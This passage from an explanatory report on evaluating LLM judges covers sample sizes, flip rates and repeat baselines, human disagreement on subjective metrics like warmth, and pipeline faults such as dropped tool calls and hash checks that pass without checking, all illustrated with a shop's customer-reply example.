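For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. If a judge is right on four of ten items, the formula gives (0.592 ± 0.359)/1.384, or about 17% to 69%. A score of seven out of ten would fall just outside this interval, but its own interval would overlap heavily with it.

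Estimating a flip rate p to within a margin m takes about z²p(1 − p)/m² items. To estimate a 10% flip rate to within four percentage points, the shop would need 3.84 × 0.10 × 0.90/0.04², or about 216 items.

Comparing two metrics takes more items. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% flip rate on warmth and a 15% flip rate on completeness, the shop would need about 680 items for each metric if the two samples were separate. Using the same replies for both metrics would usually reduce this number, because some replies are borderline on both.

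These calculations assume that the items are independent. Five edits to Tom's reply are not independent, since an unusual reply could affect all five results. Zhu's test of Claude Haiku had a similar problem, because the 180 usable answers responded to only 13 questions. Haiku accepted 10.4% of about 800 missing points. Treating the points as independent would give an interval of roughly 8% to 13%, but Zhu resampled whole questions and got 5.5% to 15.5%. The shop should likewise resample whole replies, keeping all the edits to a reply together.

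Detecting a change in average score can take far fewer items than measuring a flip rate. In the essay audit, comparing scores for the same 20 essays before and after a model update would have detected four of the five changes in severity at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays. But an average can miss instability. If a judge raises half of its scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, its average doesn't change.

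### Comparing edits with repeats

A flip rate means little without a repeat flip rate to compare it with. In a worked example, Hassell and colleagues tested DeepSeek on 250 MT-Bench items. Reordering the rubric's criteria changed 15.9% of the scores by more than the one point allowed, compared with 4.0% when the judge rescored unmodified items. One conversation's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0.

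These rates amount to about 40 and 10 items. Their 95% intervals are roughly 12–21% and 2–7%, so the new order almost certainly affected the scores. The difference of 11.9 percentage points estimates its effect better than the full 15.9%. If the new order had changed only 6% of the scores, or 15 items, the shop could not have ruled out chance.

Comparing the results item by item is better still. An item that flips on both the repeat and the edited version may be borderline, so the useful items are those that flip on only one of them. If the edit has no effect, these items should divide about equally between the two. If 34 flipped only after the edit and 4 only on the repeat, the difference would be very unlikely to be chance. Both comparisons should use the same number of runs, because an average of three scores varies less than a single score.

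Subtracting the repeat flip rate can make a very noisy judge look robust. A judge that picks pass or fail at random will change its verdict half the time on repeats and half the time after an edit, so the difference is zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues found a milder form of this when they ran a judge inside an agent harness, software that lets a model act as an agent. Rewording appeared to affect the judge less in the harness than when they called it directly, because its agreement on repeats had fallen more than its agreement after rewording. They draw no conclusions from a result if the judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of repeats. The shop could apply the same rule to each metric separately, since a judge may be steady enough to test on completeness but too noisy to test on warmth.

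### False alarms when there are many cells

The earlier table of edits to Tom's reply had 15 cells. If the shop tests each cell at the usual 5% level, a judge unaffected by any of the edits has about a 54% chance of failing at least one test, assuming the tests are independent. With three such judges, the shop should expect two or three false alarms.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of cells, which gives each cell a threshold of 0.33%. This makes real differences harder to detect, so the comparison that needed about 680 items per metric would need about 1,240. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value, then relaxes the threshold for each larger one. The shop could also choose two or three important cells in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

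In the essay audit, 16 of the 66 pairs of judges changed places in a ranking by agreement with people after a correction for severity, but none of these reversals was larger than chance could produce. Because comparing so many pairs makes chance reversals more likely, the audit repeated the analysis on shuffled data and recorded the largest reversal each time. This gave a threshold of 0.107 on the agreement measure, and the largest real reversal was 0.029. Without this check, the reversals could easily have been reported as evidence that severity distorts rankings.

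### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies measures flip rates for several subjective metrics using the same texts, scale and format, with a repeat baseline for each metric. A crossed experiment could do this with messages like Tom's. Every judge would score every reply from 1 to 5 on warmth, conciseness and completeness, in a separate call for each metric. It would then score each reply again unchanged for the baseline, and once after each edit.

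The first set of edits should be irrelevant to all three metrics, such as changing Leeds to Derby. If the edits differed between metrics, a difference in flip rates might come from the edits. The analysis could use a model like this one:

log-odds of a flip = judge + metric + edit + (judge × metric) + (edit × metric) + reply

The repeats would enter the model as an edit that changes nothing. Their effect would also need to vary by judge and metric, so that ordinary noise isn't mistaken for a reaction to the edits. The metric term covers differences that all judges share, such as being less steady on warmth than on completeness. The judge × metric term shows whether some judges are unusually steady on one metric and unsteady on another. If that term is close to zero, testing one metric is enough to choose a judge, but if it is large, the shop needs to test every metric.

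The experiment also has to distinguish real differences from noise, which isn't possible with the SummEval figures. The researchers could split the replies into two halves and correlate the judges' flip rates for warmth on one half with those on the other. If that correlation is 0.60, a correlation of 0.55 between flip rates for warmth and completeness would mean that robustness on one metric carries over almost completely to the other, while a correlation of 0.10 would mean that it hardly carries over.

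Testing sensitivity would need a second set of edits, because no single edit should affect all three metrics. Cutting the birthday might change warmth more than cutting the refund changes completeness, so detection rates could not be compared directly across metrics. The researchers could still rank the judges by detection rate on each metric and compare the rankings, to see whether the apparent carry-over of sensitivity extends to metrics such as warmth.

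The number of judges matters more than the number of replies. A correlation of 0.5 across seven judges has a 95% interval of about −0.4 to 0.9, while with 30 judges the interval is about 0.2 to 0.7. The judges should also come from many providers, because models from the same provider tend to share training data and methods. When Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, two of their four claims were no longer supported.

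With 30 judges, 220 replies, three metrics and five irrelevant edits, the experiment would take 138,600 judgments, including the original and repeat scores. The essay audit made 110,571 calls for about $460, so at the same price per call the experiment would cost under $600. Writing the 1,100 edited replies would be more work than collecting the judgments, and people would have to agree that none of the edits should change a score.

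## Who decides how a score should move when quality is subjective

Separate tests for each metric require someone to predict how each edit should change the score. For warmth, that prediction is an opinion. If removing the mention of the birthday from Tom's reply doesn't change the judge's score, the judge fails the shop's test, but its score may simply match the opinion of customers who find that line overfamiliar.

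A failed test can therefore mean a bad judge or a bad test. In the worked example from Hassell and colleagues, DeepSeek completely failed to detect edits that broke a formatting requirement. This is a fault only if the rubric gives credit for formatting, since otherwise the score should not change.

The best objection to separate tests is that someone has to decide how a score should move when quality is subjective. No procedure fully answers this objection, but it matters much less for some edits than for others. Hardly anyone would dispute, for example, that adding an insult makes an apology colder. Testers therefore need to find out which expected score changes few people would dispute.

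### Asking people

Chen and colleagues left the decision to human annotators. Their protocol for scientific claims has four steps:

1. A model writes an edit that should either make the claim go further than its evidence or leave its meaning alone.
2. A model from a different family checks that the facts are the same, that only the intended feature has changed and that the two versions are similar in style.
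3. Three annotators independently compare the versions, without knowing which is the edit or what it was for. They decide whether either version claims more than the evidence supports, and quote the words responsible.
4. Judges from other model families score both versions.

The separation matters because models can make the same mistakes. If the model used to set the right answer missed the same changes as the judge, the judge would look accurate where both were wrong.

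Before collecting any data, the researchers decided that pairs of annotators had to give the same answer at least 75% of the time for each kind of edit. They labeled any kind that fell short "not measurable" and left it out. They used raw agreement because using kappa would have excluded one of their clearest cases. The annotators agreed on 97.6% of changes of register, but kappa was only 0.32 because nearly every answer was "no difference".

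A kind of edit can meet the 75% agreement minimum even if the three annotators split on up to 37.5% of its items. A two-to-one split counts as one-third agreement because only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees. If u is the share of unanimous items and the rest split two to one, agreement is u + (1 − u)/3, which reaches 0.75 when u is 62.5%. In the final set, annotators split on 29 of the 246 edits that should have changed the verdict.

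The annotators caught faults that the checking model had missed. They judged that 42 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim had not done so. Many of those 42 restated a single observation as a general fact. The annotators mostly agreed with each other about edits of this kind, and judged that only 26 of the 45 had worked, so the failures came from the model that wrote the edits.

Lengthening was harder. The model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. Three new versions of the prompt didn't stop this, but a program that searched for a list of such phrases did. The share of lengthened sentences that most annotators thought changed the original claim fell from 67% to 11%.

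Agreement was still low because one annotator thought that describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it. That annotator marked 32 of 46 sentences as changed, and the other two marked only 3. Carelessness is unlikely, since the same person agreed with the others about 88% of the time on the main set. The instructions had not covered whether a more precise description counts as a change.

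Three annotators are too few to show how common the dissenter's view is. A third of all readers might share it, or almost none. The shop would need more annotators to rate warmth, and it would have to decide whether to ask managers or customers. Managers know the company's standards, but customers receive the replies.

### Reading the answer from the rubric

MAWILE's planner, a language model, reads the judge's configuration and some sample items, then proposes a set of edits. In the worked example, it proposed nine invariance tests and five directional ones, with a reason for each. It excluded length changes from the invariance tests because the rubric rewarded depth, so a longer answer might deserve a higher score. It kept a test that reordered the criteria, which shouldn't affect any score. The user could change the plan before running it.

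The rubric is a sensible place to start, because it can explain why two tests have opposite expected results for the same edit. MAWILE's catalogue lists changing how confident an answer sounds as harmless by default, but Chen and colleagues expect a judge to react when "may" is removed from a claim. The first expectation suits a judge that scores correctness, while the second suits one that scores whether claims are overstated.

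But a rubric answers only the questions its writers thought of. The shop's rubric, for example, leaves open whether a refund counts as warmth. If the planner picks an answer anyway, it adds its own judgment to the rubric.

A test based on the rubric also can't show that the rubric is right. If the rubric rewards personal details that most customers find intrusive, a judge can pass every test and still give the highest scores to replies containing them. Hassell and colleagues acknowledge that a stable judge may be applying an incorrect rubric.

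### Having a model check the edits

MAWILE also has a validation agent, a model that rejects edits if they don't work as intended. Users can choose different models to write the edits, check them and judge the results. RAND's harness lets a person review the altered texts too.

A checking model is useful for questions with clear answers, such as whether the delivery date is still there, but it is less reliable at judging whether a change matters. An early version of Chen and colleagues' pipeline kept an edit only if the checking model classified the claim as broader than before. The model rejected all 12 edits to a claim's strength that reached this stage, each time identifying the change but describing it as unimportant. Over a larger set, it detected 24.1% of the edits to scope and only 8.8% of those to strength.

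Filtering edits this way makes judges look better than they are. Suppose the shop writes 100 colder replies and its judge detects 30 of them. If the checking model keeps only 40 replies, including 25 of the 30 the judge detected, the judge's detection rate rises from 30% to 63%. The rate rises because the filter has removed most of the edits that are hard for models to detect.

Human review won't correct this if reviewers see only the edits the model accepted. They may also be too ready to approve a reply labeled "colder". It would be better to show them both versions without labels and ask which is warmer.

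### Damaging a text by degrees

A tester who can't say what score a damaged text deserves may still know that a badly damaged one should score lower than a slightly damaged one. *EvalSense* (Dejl and Pearson, 2026), software from NHS England, uses this idea to test methods of scoring clinical notes.

Six models wrote notes from 120 conversations between doctors and patients. Another set of prompts then produced three kinds of altered note. The mildest kept the medical meaning and changed only the wording. The next made small changes to test results, symptoms, history and treatment. The most severe changed these enough to affect the clinical interpretation. A good measure of correctness should score the mildest changes highest and the most severe lowest, whatever the exact scores.

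The researchers tested 13 scoring methods. The eight that used LLMs had average correlations of 0.92 to 0.999 with the expected order. The highest average among the other five was 0.43, and ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, had an average of 0.05. This makes sense because a method that counts matching words can penalise a faithful paraphrase as heavily as a wrong dose.

The near-perfect results show that the LLM judges could tell a faithful note from a seriously altered one, which is a low standard, but not that the judges were interchangeable. With a detailed prompt, a judge based on Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of 0.999 and one based on Llama 3.1 8B had 0.995. But when they scored the original notes, the Llama judge ranked Qwen3 8B first among the six models and the Gemma judge ranked it fifth. A hospital using these scores to choose a model to write its notes could have made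 a different choice depending on the judge.

A correct order also doesn't determine how far apart the scores should be, since 5, 4.9 and 4.8 fit it as well as 5, 3 and 1. The order came from the instructions to the rewriting model, so a "small" change to a treatment plan could occasionally have been more serious than a "large" one.

The shop could avoid that last problem by making each version of a reply keep all the damage from the one before. It could remove the mention of the birthday from Tom's reply, then remove the apology as well, and then add "Please check the tracking page before contacting us." Managers who disagree about the birthday would probably still agree that the last version is colder than the original. They would still disagree about the first step, so damaging a reply in stages avoids arguments about how far a score should fall but not about which way it should move.

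### How the edits and the tolerance affect the result

Even when everyone agrees on which way a score should move, the test result depends on which model wrote the edits. Hassell and colleagues ran the same tests on the same judges with edits by two models, Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3. On average, the choice of model changed the flip rate after irrelevant edits by 0.5 percentage points and the rate at which judges detected damaging edits by 7.5 points.

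The gap in detection differed greatly between benchmarks, which the average does not show. It was about 4 points on MT-Bench and 11 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the same judge, DeepSeek, detected 49% of Qwen's damage and 68% of Kimi's, so a claim that it "detects 68% of errors" would depend partly on the kind of damage Kimi produced.

The choice of model changed detection by 7.5 points and flips after irrelevant edits by only 0.5, but flips were also much rarer. Relative to the average rates, the contrast is smaller, at about 15% for detection and 8% for flips. Some of the change is also ordinary variation, since the judges' accuracy on unaltered items, which the edits can't affect, differed by an average of 1.3 points between the two sets of runs.

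There is still good reason to expect a larger effect on detection, because damaging edits can differ greatly in how much harm they do, while harmless edits should do none. If the shop wants to compare judges, it should test them all on the same damaged replies and not draw strong conclusions from the absolute detection rate.

The tolerance can affect the result just as much. MAWILE's worked example used a one-point tolerance for invariance tests and none for directional tests. Suppose the scores of ten edited replies change by 0, 0, 0, 0, +1, −1, −1, −1, −2 and −3. The table shows the result under different tolerances.

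| What counts as a change | Flip rate if the edit was harmless | Detection rate if the edit was damaging |
|---|---|---|
| Any movement | 60% | 50% |
| Two points or more | 20% | 20% |

Under the rules of the worked example, this judge would get the better figure in both tests. It would have a flip rate of 20% on harmless edits and detect 50% of damaging ones, although its scores moved the same way in each test. Using one threshold for both would remove the advantage.

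Counting any drop as detection is especially risky when the scores are averages of several runs. Averages rarely tie, so an edit with no effect would produce a slightly lower average about half the time. The shop should have the judge rescore unedited replies and count how often the average shows any drop.

A one-point tolerance also means more on a shorter scale, because it covers a quarter of the range from 1 to 5 but only a ninth of the range from 1 to 10. If the shop accepts only replies that score 4 or above, the tolerance would treat a fall from 4 to 3 as no change, even though the shop would now reject the reply. A better threshold might be the smallest score difference at which managers can usually tell which reply is warmer. The shop should choose this threshold before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to pick one that suits the judge it prefers.

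### Edits that divide the annotators

The simplest way to handle an edit people disagree about is to exclude it. This avoids failing the judge unfairly, but it can remove a whole type of test. Chen and colleagues dropped the two kinds of lengthening, which made up 92 of their 190 supposedly harmless edits. Their judges' high invariance was therefore measured without testing length, one of the best-known sources of bias in LLM judges.

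Another option is to keep the disputed items and report them separately. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a conversation. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The table shows the results for the rest, grouped by how many people chose the most common rating.

| People who chose the most common rating | Human agreement | Judge's agreement on the rating scale | Judge's agreement on a binary verdict |
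|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| Three or four of five | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The figures support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the judge's performance depends heavily on how much people agree. Human agreement had to rise between the rows, because the researchers grouped the items by it, but the judge's agreement on the rating scale rose by only 0.04. The judge did badly even where people mostly agreed, which an overall average would have hidden, so ambiguous items can't be its main problem.

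The third option is to compare the judge's spread of answers with the spread among people. One common measure is total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ|share of people who chose an answer − share of judge verdicts with that answer|

If half the managers think cutting the refund should lower the warmth score, half think it should make no difference, and ten judges all lower it, the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The distance would be 0 if the judges split the same way as the managers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) takes this approach, treating the spread of human answers as the target instead of as noise around one correct label.

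*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the votes of nine LLM judges with 100 human answers per item. The task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average distance between the judges' votes and the human answers was 0.19 on the items where people agreed most and 0.35 where they agreed least. The researchers suggest that the judges tended to settle on one answer when people were divided.

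Part of that increase would occur even with perfect judges. Nine people picked at random from an evenly divided population would differ from it by about 0.14 on average, because nine is a small sample. For a population divided 95 to 5, the figure is about 0.06. Sampling error is too small to explain the whole increase, but anyone using the measure should also calculate it for a random group of people of the same size.

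Even if the spread of the judge's scores matches the managers' across a whole set of replies, the judge may be unsure about replies on which the managers agree. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that a judge can agree with people about quality overall and still find different items difficult. The shop should also check that the replies its judge is unsure about are the ones the managers disagree about.

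### When one person would accept several answers

All three options assume that each person has one answer, but some managers would accept either a 4 or a 5. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how forms that allow only one answer affect the choice of a judge. It is a revised version of the paper whose rating model appeared earlier.

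Suppose ten managers must say whether a reply is warm. Four would accept only "yes", three would accept only "no", and three would accept either. If those three all tick "yes", the record shows seven votes to three. The same answers can give four different targets for a judge:

| What the shop keeps | Result for this reply | How it compares the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The most common single choice | Yes | Does the judge choose it? |
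| The share of single choices | Yes 70%, no 30% | Distance between the two distributions |
| Every answer that at least half would accept | Yes and no | Is the judge's choice among them? |
| The share who would accept each answer | Yes 70%, no 60% | Average squared difference |

Suppose the shop runs two judges ten times each. Judge A accepts the same answers as the managers, in the same proportions, but chooses "no" whenever it would accept either answer, so it answers "yes" four times. Judge B never accepts both answers, and answers "yes" seven times and "no" three times. By the first two measures, only B matches the managers perfectly. If the shop asks both judges for every answer they would accept, the last measure gives A an error of 0 and B an error of (0² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.045.

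Guerdan and colleagues argue that the last measure is the right target because it lets whoever uses the scores decide how to treat ambiguous cases. A shop that wants to catch any reply that might seem cold can count A's uncertain cases as failures, but it can't do the same with B because B's output doesn't show which cases are uncertain.

They also prove that when people can pick only one option, their choices can't show which sets of answers they would accept, unless the form has an option for each possible set. A yes-or-no question needs only one more option, such as "could be either", but a scale from 1 to 5 has 31 possible sets, so it is easier to let people tick every score they find reasonable.

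The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The usual single-choice methods picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked with sets of answers. In the main example, which concerns toxic online comments, the single-choice method ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh. Mistral Small ranked first when sets of answers were used.

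That example is less convincing than it looks because the dataset, Civil Comments, records only one choice per rater for each comment. In an earlier version of the analysis, with five judges, the researchers therefore had to assume what else people would have accepted. They used a parameter, β, for the chance that someone who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". A comment counted as toxic if at least half the raters would accept that label, and the table shows how often each judge led to the same decision as the human ratings.

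| Assumed β | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

Which judge is better depends entirely on β, and we can't determine β from the data. The right-hand column also looks like the results of a judge that accepts "toxic" for every comment, because such a judge would be right more often as β rises and more comments count as toxic by the human standard. The eight-judge comparison used the same dataset, so its ranking probably depends on a similar assumption.

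The argument for collecting sets of answers still holds, because a dataset that contained them would have resolved the question. The researchers' simulations also suggest that collecting sets need not require more ratings. With one rating per item, a form that covered every possible set picked judges as good as those an incomplete form picked with three.

The shop can use the same method to set the expected effect of an edit. It could show ten people both versions of a reply, in random order, and ask them to tick every change in the warmth score they would find reasonable: up, unchanged or down. Suppose the edit removes the refund from Tom's reply, and seven people would accept a lower score, six no change and none a higher score. The judge then fails only if it raises the score.

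This is fairer to the judge but also easier to pass. A judge that never changed its scores would be right about the refund and every other edit where "unchanged" was acceptable. The shop therefore still needs many edits that nearly everyone agrees should move the score, and it should report the judge's results on those separately.

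## Whether the judge receives the content it is meant to judge

Suppose Tom had pressed a button in the shop's helpdesk software that adds a refund confirmation below his message, instead of typing the sentence about the refund. Maya would see the confirmation, but the helpdesk might store it in a separate field. If the program that prepares the judge's text copies only the message field, the judge will read a reply that ignores her request. It will correctly give that text a low score for completeness, even though the reply Maya received did address her request.

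Tests of the judge can't detect this, because they start from the text the judge receives. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that an ordinary LLM judge works only from that text and the context supplied with it. The judge could therefore pass every invariance and directional test even if the refund was missing from every reply it received. The managers' ratings might not help either. If the managers read the same prepared text, they would also mark the reply down. If they read the reply in the helpdesk, their disagreement with the judge would look like the judge's error.

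A judge can even appear to detect errors that are missing from its input. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk and made 300 faulty cases, each by adding one error to a correctly handled case. In 200 of them, the error didn't change the reply to the customer. For example, an agent might issue a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. A judge that read only the customer's request and the reply therefore received identical text for the faulty and correct versions. It flagged both equally often, but its flag rates on the faulty versions, which ranged from 34% to 76% depending on the type of error, could be mistaken for moderate sensitivity if reported alone.

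When the same model received a record of every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty cases and none of 100 correct ones. But receiving the content wasn't always enough. In another 50 cases, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. The judge flagged one of the promises in all 8 of its cases but the other three in only 1 of 42, although nothing in the record supported them. The shop therefore needs to check the judge's input as well as test the judge.

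Missing material can matter more than the choice of judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges on whether claims had support in a source document, and varied only whether the judges saw the document. Balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.565–0.587 without the document and 0.775–0.795 with it. The worst judge with the document beat the best one without it, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Judging warmth depends less on outside facts, but without Maya's message, a judge can't tell whether Tom mentioned the birthday because he had read what she wrote or because he had confused her with another customer.

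### A renderer that dropped every tool call

The 53 blank steps mentioned earlier, from *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, show how such a fault can distort results. A program called the renderer turned recordings of AI agents at work into text for the judge. It copied messages and the results of tool calls but omitted the calls themselves, so a step looked blank if the agent had acted only through a tool call. The other seven of the 60 steps had also lost their calls but still contained some text.

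The 60 steps came from 30 recordings. From each one, the researchers took a step that the benchmark labels as an error and an earlier step that it labels as correct. They wanted to know whether a judge flags more errors when it can see what happened afterwards. Each step therefore had a short input, which stopped at that step, and a full input, which continued to the end of the recording. A judge read each input twice, and the researchers counted a flag only if it called the step an error both times. They measured the effect of the later material with a contrast:

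G = (F_E − P_E) − (F_C − P_C)

F and P are the numbers of steps flagged in the full and short inputs, and E and C stand for error steps and correct steps. G is therefore the number of flags that the later material adds on error steps, minus the number it adds on correct steps. For Claude Opus 5, the results were:

G with the calls missing = (17 − 2) − (2 − 0) = 13

G with the calls restored = (22 − 20) − (2 − 2) = 2

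The missing calls made hindsight seem to help Opus a great deal. Opus had answered "cannot decide" on the error steps that were blank in the short inputs, and this counted as no flag. The full inputs included the results of the missing calls, so Opus had something to judge. Of its 17 flags on error steps in the full inputs, 14 were on steps that had been blank in the short ones.

The drop of 11 is unlikely to be chance, since its 95% interval is 0.17 to 0.53 per recording, or about 5 to 16 across the 30 recordings. The interval for the remaining contrast includes zero, so hindsight may not have helped Opus at all. Even the repaired inputs were still missing the tools' names in the tool results and the tools' definitions in the customer-service recordings.

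### How five judges handled the blank steps

The researchers gave the same inputs to four more judges. Every column in the table except the last covers the short inputs. The two middle columns show the number of error steps flagged (out of 30) minus the number of correct steps flagged (out of 30), so a higher figure means the judge told them apart better.

| Judge | Blank error steps flagged (of 26) | Blank correct steps flagged (of 27) | Extra flags on errors, calls missing | Extra flags on errors, calls restored | G, missing → restored |
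|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 13 → 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 13 | 7 | 10 | 0 → 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 22 | −1 | 13 | 5 → 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 4 → 0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 19 | 17 | 4 | 12 | −1 → 0 |

Opus abstained at least once on every blank step. Sonnet abstained often but still flagged about a quarter of the blank steps as errors. The other three judges mostly treated blank steps as errors, and Luna flagged more of the blank correct steps than of the blank error steps. These differences may not be due only to the models, because Opus opened its inputs as files while the others received them in the prompt, and some settings and dates also differed.

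Only Opus showed the large fall in G, and Terra's G rose. The two middle columns give stronger evidence that the omission mattered, since restoring the calls helped all five judges separate errors from correct steps. On the short inputs with calls missing, Luna did no better than random flagging.

None of the judges' answers identified the missing calls. An abstention might mean that a step was blank or hard to judge, and a flag on a blank error step looks like a correct answer. Someone who saw only that Terra had flagged 22 of the 30 error steps would have had no reason to check its input.

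A judge is better at noticing gaps when it has a list of what the text should contain. In *AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, judges check an agent's record against a list of the evidence it needed to find. When the researchers deleted one required piece of evidence, the judge lowered its rating for exactly that piece in 73% of cases. But it missed the gap in the other 27%, and a lower rating penalizes the agent for evidence the pipeline may have lost. It is safer to have a program compare the judge's input with the source.

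### What a matching hash shows

To detect later changes, the pipeline stored a hash of every input, which is a short code calculated from the file's exact contents. Changing a single character gives a different hash, so a match shows that the file hasn't changed since its hash was stored. This check couldn't catch the defective inputs. Every one of them matched its stored hash, because the calls were already missing when the pipeline calculated it.

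A hash check can also fail to detect a changed file. One program calculated the expected hash from the text it had just loaded, then hashed the same text again and compared the two. The hashes would always match, even if someone had altered the file the day before. The program needed to compare the text against a hash stored before the change.

In another test, the researchers changed only the line-ending characters in a file. The program that copied the inputs into a folder for the judge converted those characters to a standard form before calculating the hash, so it accepted the changed file, and the judge's stand-in read bytes that had not been checked. This change would hardly affect a warmth rating, but hashing a converted version instead of the original bytes could also hide a change that does matter, such as a pound sign turned into a question mark.

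### Four obligations and their tests

The researchers propose four obligations for a pipeline and a test for each. The table adapts the tests to the shop.

| Obligation | What went wrong in the pipeline | A test for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Required content survives conversion | The renderer dropped every tool call | Convert a reply whose refund is only in the separate field, and check that the amount appears in the right place |
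| Each checker covers its requirements | Two checkers accepted a tool result that had no matching call | Break every rule in turn and confirm that the checker objects |
| A failed check stops later use | Later steps used an input from a failed run | Make a check fail, start the judging as usual, and confirm that nothing reaches the judge |
| The judge reads the bytes last checked | A file changed after its check and was still used | Change a checked file and confirm that the pipeline refuses it |

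All of these tests can run without a live judge. The researchers replaced the judge with a small program that recorded its input, so they could see exactly what text the judge would have received. Each test should also include a valid input that the pipeline must accept, because otherwise a checker that rejected everything would pass.

Content can be lost at any point between the record and its reader. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) studied software that splits a question into parts for several copies of a model. Before the split, 75 of 150 questions included answer options. Afterwards, the copy at any given position in the sequence received them in at most five cases.

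A pipeline can also add content. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined 2,334 records of agents handling airline customers. In 68% of them, the grading program had replayed the correct solution and saved those actions in the list of the agent's own actions. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls but appeared to have carried out the entire solution, so a judge reading them would have praised it for work it had not done. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports a similar bug, in which software filled gaps in models' answers from the answer key. The bug cut the number of unanimous conflicts the audit found from 134 to 12.

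Liu recommends labelling every recorded action with who produced it. The shop may need such labels too. If the helpdesk adds "We're so sorry for the trouble!" to every message, the judge should count that sentence when scoring the message Maya received, but not when scoring Tom's writing.

### Checkers that pass without checking

The two checkers in the table seem to be a sensible precaution. The researchers wrote both after discovering the missing calls, so both account for that fault. The checkers follow the same written plan with ten requirements, but the person who wrote the second hadn't read the code that contained the first. Both passed the real inputs.

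To find out how reliable a pass was, the researchers broke the requirements in 34 ways that both checkers should have been able to detect. At least one checker flagged the problem in 33 cases. In the remaining case, neither flagged an added tool result that no call had produced. The plan required a one-to-one match between calls and results, but both checkers confirmed only that every call had a result, not that every result had a call. Two checkers that share a plan are less independent than they look.

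The fix had to account for tool calls from simulated customers, who made 40 of the 311 calls in the recordings. A version that looked for calls only from the agent wrongly rejected the results of all 40.

A checker can also pass a text because it is looking for things the text could not contain. In *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from Russian codes of professional ethics and then adapted the software to English codes. Their banned-word checker still used a list of Russian words, so it found none in the English text and reported a pass. The researchers found twelve such faults, all in language-dependent steps that reported success.

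For this reason, Anichkov and colleagues don't count a check as coverage unless it can stop the pipeline. An advisory check reports no problems when the data is clean, but also when nobody has written the check yet. In an example from Liu, a program for rescoring old records rebuilt the simulated setting without the customers' tools. It printed a warning each time an action failed but kept running, and it produced scores that looked ordinary but were 59 to 82 percentage points too low.

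### Which controls stopped which faults

*Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* then created 19 faults and added three controls to the pipeline one at a time. The table shows which control first stopped each fault.

| Control | Faults it stopped | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when any step or check fails | Deleted or altered tool calls (6), corrupted hashes (3), invalid data in a record (1), old files left behind by an earlier run (1) | 11 |
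| Check the exact files before use | Inputs changed after they were copied for the judge (3), an extra file (1) | 4 |
| Match every tool result to a call | Results with no call (3) | 3 |
| None | A leftover script that never ran | 1 |

With no controls, 14 of the 19 faults led the judge's stand-in to read altered or outdated text. The simplest control was enough for more than half of the 19, because the pipeline had already detected those faults and later steps had ignored the errors. A team with little time should start with that control.

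The controls may work less well elsewhere. The researchers wrote the faults knowing how the code worked, and they developed and tested the controls on the same 30 recordings. They ran only two cases without faults, which is too few to show how often the controls would reject good inputs. The controls would also still accept the change in line endings, because the exact check begins only after the files are copied. The stand-in could check a file as it read it, but the tool Opus used to open files did not.

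This evidence also comes from a single pipeline, which the researchers chose because they had found a fault in it, so it can't show how common such faults are. Liu found four faults in two well-maintained public leaderboards within a few days, which suggests that they aren't rare, although the graders there were mostly ordinary programs. The judges in the 30 recordings were also assessing whether a step was correct rather than a subjective quality. Nobody has measured how much missing content changes a warmth score, and the effect would depend on whether the pipeline lost an apology or a tracking number.

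### An input contract for Tom's reply

All four obligations assume that somebody has written down what the judge should receive. The shop's contract could look like this:

| Part of the input | Rule | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's messages | Include all of them up to Tom's reply, in order and in full | Compare their number and text with the helpdesk record |
| Tom's reply | Include everything Maya received, with any refund confirmation where she saw it | Compare it with the sent message and the separate fields |
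| The rubric | Include the current criteria for the metric being scored | Compare it with the stored version |
| Later messages | Leave them out | Confirm that nothing is dated after the reply |
| Earlier scores, managers' ratings and test labels | Leave them out | Search the finished input for them |
| Changes of format | Allow the removal of email code and extra spaces, but no change to words, numbers or currency signs | Compare the finished input with the source after the same changes |

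The judge doesn't see later messages because Maya's answer would give it a hint. If she wrote back "Thank you, that's so kind", the judge might score her gratitude instead of Tom's reply. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of AI agents, the judges likewise see what the agent saw at each step, including the available tools, but nothing that happened later.

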